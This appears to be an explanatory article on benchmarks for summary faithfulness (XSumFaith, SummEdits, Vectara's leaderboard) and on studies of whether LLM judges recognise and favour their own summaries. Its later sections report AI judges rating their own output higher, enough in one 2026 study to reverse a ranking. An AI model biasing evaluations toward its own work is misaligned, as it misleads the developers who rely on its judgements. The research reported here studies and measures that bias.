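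XSumFaith is hard partly because its summaries reword the articles heavily, so a checker can't rely on matching phrases. The summaries also combine facts from different parts of an article in one sentence, so a method that looks for a single supporting sentence fails. For example, "A ferry that ran aground because of a faulty depth gauge will not sail until Friday" follows from the ferry story, but no sentence in the story supports all of it.

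The XSumFaith labels cause a different problem for current models, because Maynez and colleagues' annotators marked a detail as unsupported if it wasn't in the article, even if it was true. A model judge may accept a summary that adds the year of Zac Goldsmith's 2016 run for mayor because the year is correct, and the test then counts this as a mistake. Telling the judge to use only the article should help, but a low score can still come from the judge using outside facts rather than misreading the article.

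Developers still use CoGenSumm and XSumFaith, which are among the tests in the August 2026 report on *Thomson*, a model that Thomson Reuters built by training an open Qwen model further. The report's main results table has a single row for factuality, which presumably includes both tests. Thomson scored 73.7% on factuality, compared with 76.2% for the original Qwen model and 59.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. Nearly all the models in the table scored above 90% on maths. The labels in the factuality tests may explain some of the gap between the maths and factuality scores, but the combined row can't show how much.

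#### Old errors and new ones

The summaries in these sets come from systems built before 2020, which made errors that current models rarely make. For example, See and colleagues' network, trained on XSum, wrote "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", an error that a checker can catch by comparing names. According to Liu and colleagues, the errors of the 2026 models are concentrated in claims that need reasoning or that combine several parts of the source, so a checker could do well on XSumFaith and still miss them.

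Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, where they grouped the labelled summaries from existing test sets by the age of the system that wrote them. Even the newest of those systems are now old. Much of the recent progress in detecting errors was on summaries from the oldest systems, and no checker was best in every group.

One way around this is to make the errors on purpose. SummEdits, another test by Laban and colleagues, changes a few words in correct summaries, so the true and false versions are almost identical. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) uses it to test a program that corrects news summaries. A model from one company splits the summary into claims, usually three to seven. Two models from other companies then check each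 claim against the article, Wikipedia and the open web, and the program rewrites only the claims the evidence contradicts. Xie and Ni report better factual consistency with little change to the rest of the summary.

The program would treat true facts that a summary adds to its article differently from XSumFaith's labels, because it can look up details such as the year of a mayoral election. But the edited summaries are artificial, and it is unclear how often current models make the same kind of error, where one word is swapped for another.

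#### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has published a hallucination leaderboard since 2023. The company gives each chat model a document and asks for a summary based only on it. A separate model then estimates whether the document supports the summary. The leaderboard ranks chat models by the share of their summaries that fail this check.

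Vectara's original leaderboard had about 1,000 short documents, mostly from CNN/Daily Mail. Those articles are easy to summarise faithfully, since a model can copy a few sentences from near the top, and the best models' error rates had fallen to around 1%. In November 2025, Vectara switched to about 7,700 new documents, many of them far longer, from fields such as law, medicine and finance as well as news. Error rates rose sharply for most models. Rates from the old and new leaderboards therefore can't be compared, and the current ranking is a poor guide to how models perform on CNN/Daily Mail.

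Like other faithfulness tests, the leaderboard also has the weakness that a summary can avoid errors by containing very little. For example, "A ferry ran aground" would pass as a summary of any article about a ferry running aground.

### Whether a model can pick out its own summaries

Developers often ask a model to judge a set of summaries that includes some of its own. If the model can recognise its own writing, its judgement may be biased. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this on both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*.

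"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" (Panickssery et al., 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on summaries they wrote of 1,000 articles from each of XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. Each model saw an article with two summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model, and had to say which it had written. In a separate prompt, it had to say which was better. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time without any training for the task, where guessing would give 50%.

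Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples of the recognition task. Both passed 90% accuracy, and their preference for their own summaries also rose. Across the different versions of the models, this preference increased roughly linearly with the ability to recognise their own summaries. Human raters considered the summaries about equally good, so quality doesn't explain the preference.

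To check whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect, they also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the one that is easier to read. They took the results as evidence that recognition causes the preference. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed recognition and observed the preference, but fine-tuning a model to look for its own style could also change its judgements in ways unrelated to self-recognition.

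#### Replications and objections

The simplest objection is that a model asked to pick its own summary may be picking the better one. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions that models wrote to identify themselves, instead of news articles, and found no consistent self-recognition. The models tended to choose the answer they judged best, whichever model had written it, and different models agreed on which answers were best. If this also happens with summaries, GPT-4 might score 73.5% partly because it wrote better summaries than the weaker models and could tell they were better.

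Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found more evidence of self-recognition in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, which included both news datasets. The chat version of Llama 3 8B could reliably tell its own text from people's, but the base version couldn't. Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model learned during instruction tuning what its own output looks like. They also found a direction in the model's internal activity that they could use to make it claim or deny having written a text. But a model's text is easier to tell from a person's than from another model's.

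In *Know Thyself?*, a larger test from 2025, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues asked ten newer models whether they had written a given text, and which of the ten had written it. Only four of the models ever named themselves as the author, and accuracy was rarely above chance. Most of the models attributed texts to GPT or Claude, regardless of which model had written them. The results suggest that models have no general ability to recognise themselves, but they don't directly contradict the 2024 result, because judging one text on its own is harder than comparing two summaries of the same article.

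A model could also favour its own text without recognising it. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that models give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them, whether or not they wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so this alone would produce some self-preference. It would also explain why a judge might favour text from a similar model.

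The most recent evidence that self-preference can change a result comes from Liu and colleagues, who calculated their 2026 rankings with and without each model's ratings of its own summaries. For some combinations of model and quality rated, including those ratings reversed the order of the human and model summaries. One biased judge out of five can do this when the scores are close. If four judges rate a model's summaries 4.0 on average and the model rates them 4.8, the overall average is 4.16, which would be higher than a human score of 4.1.
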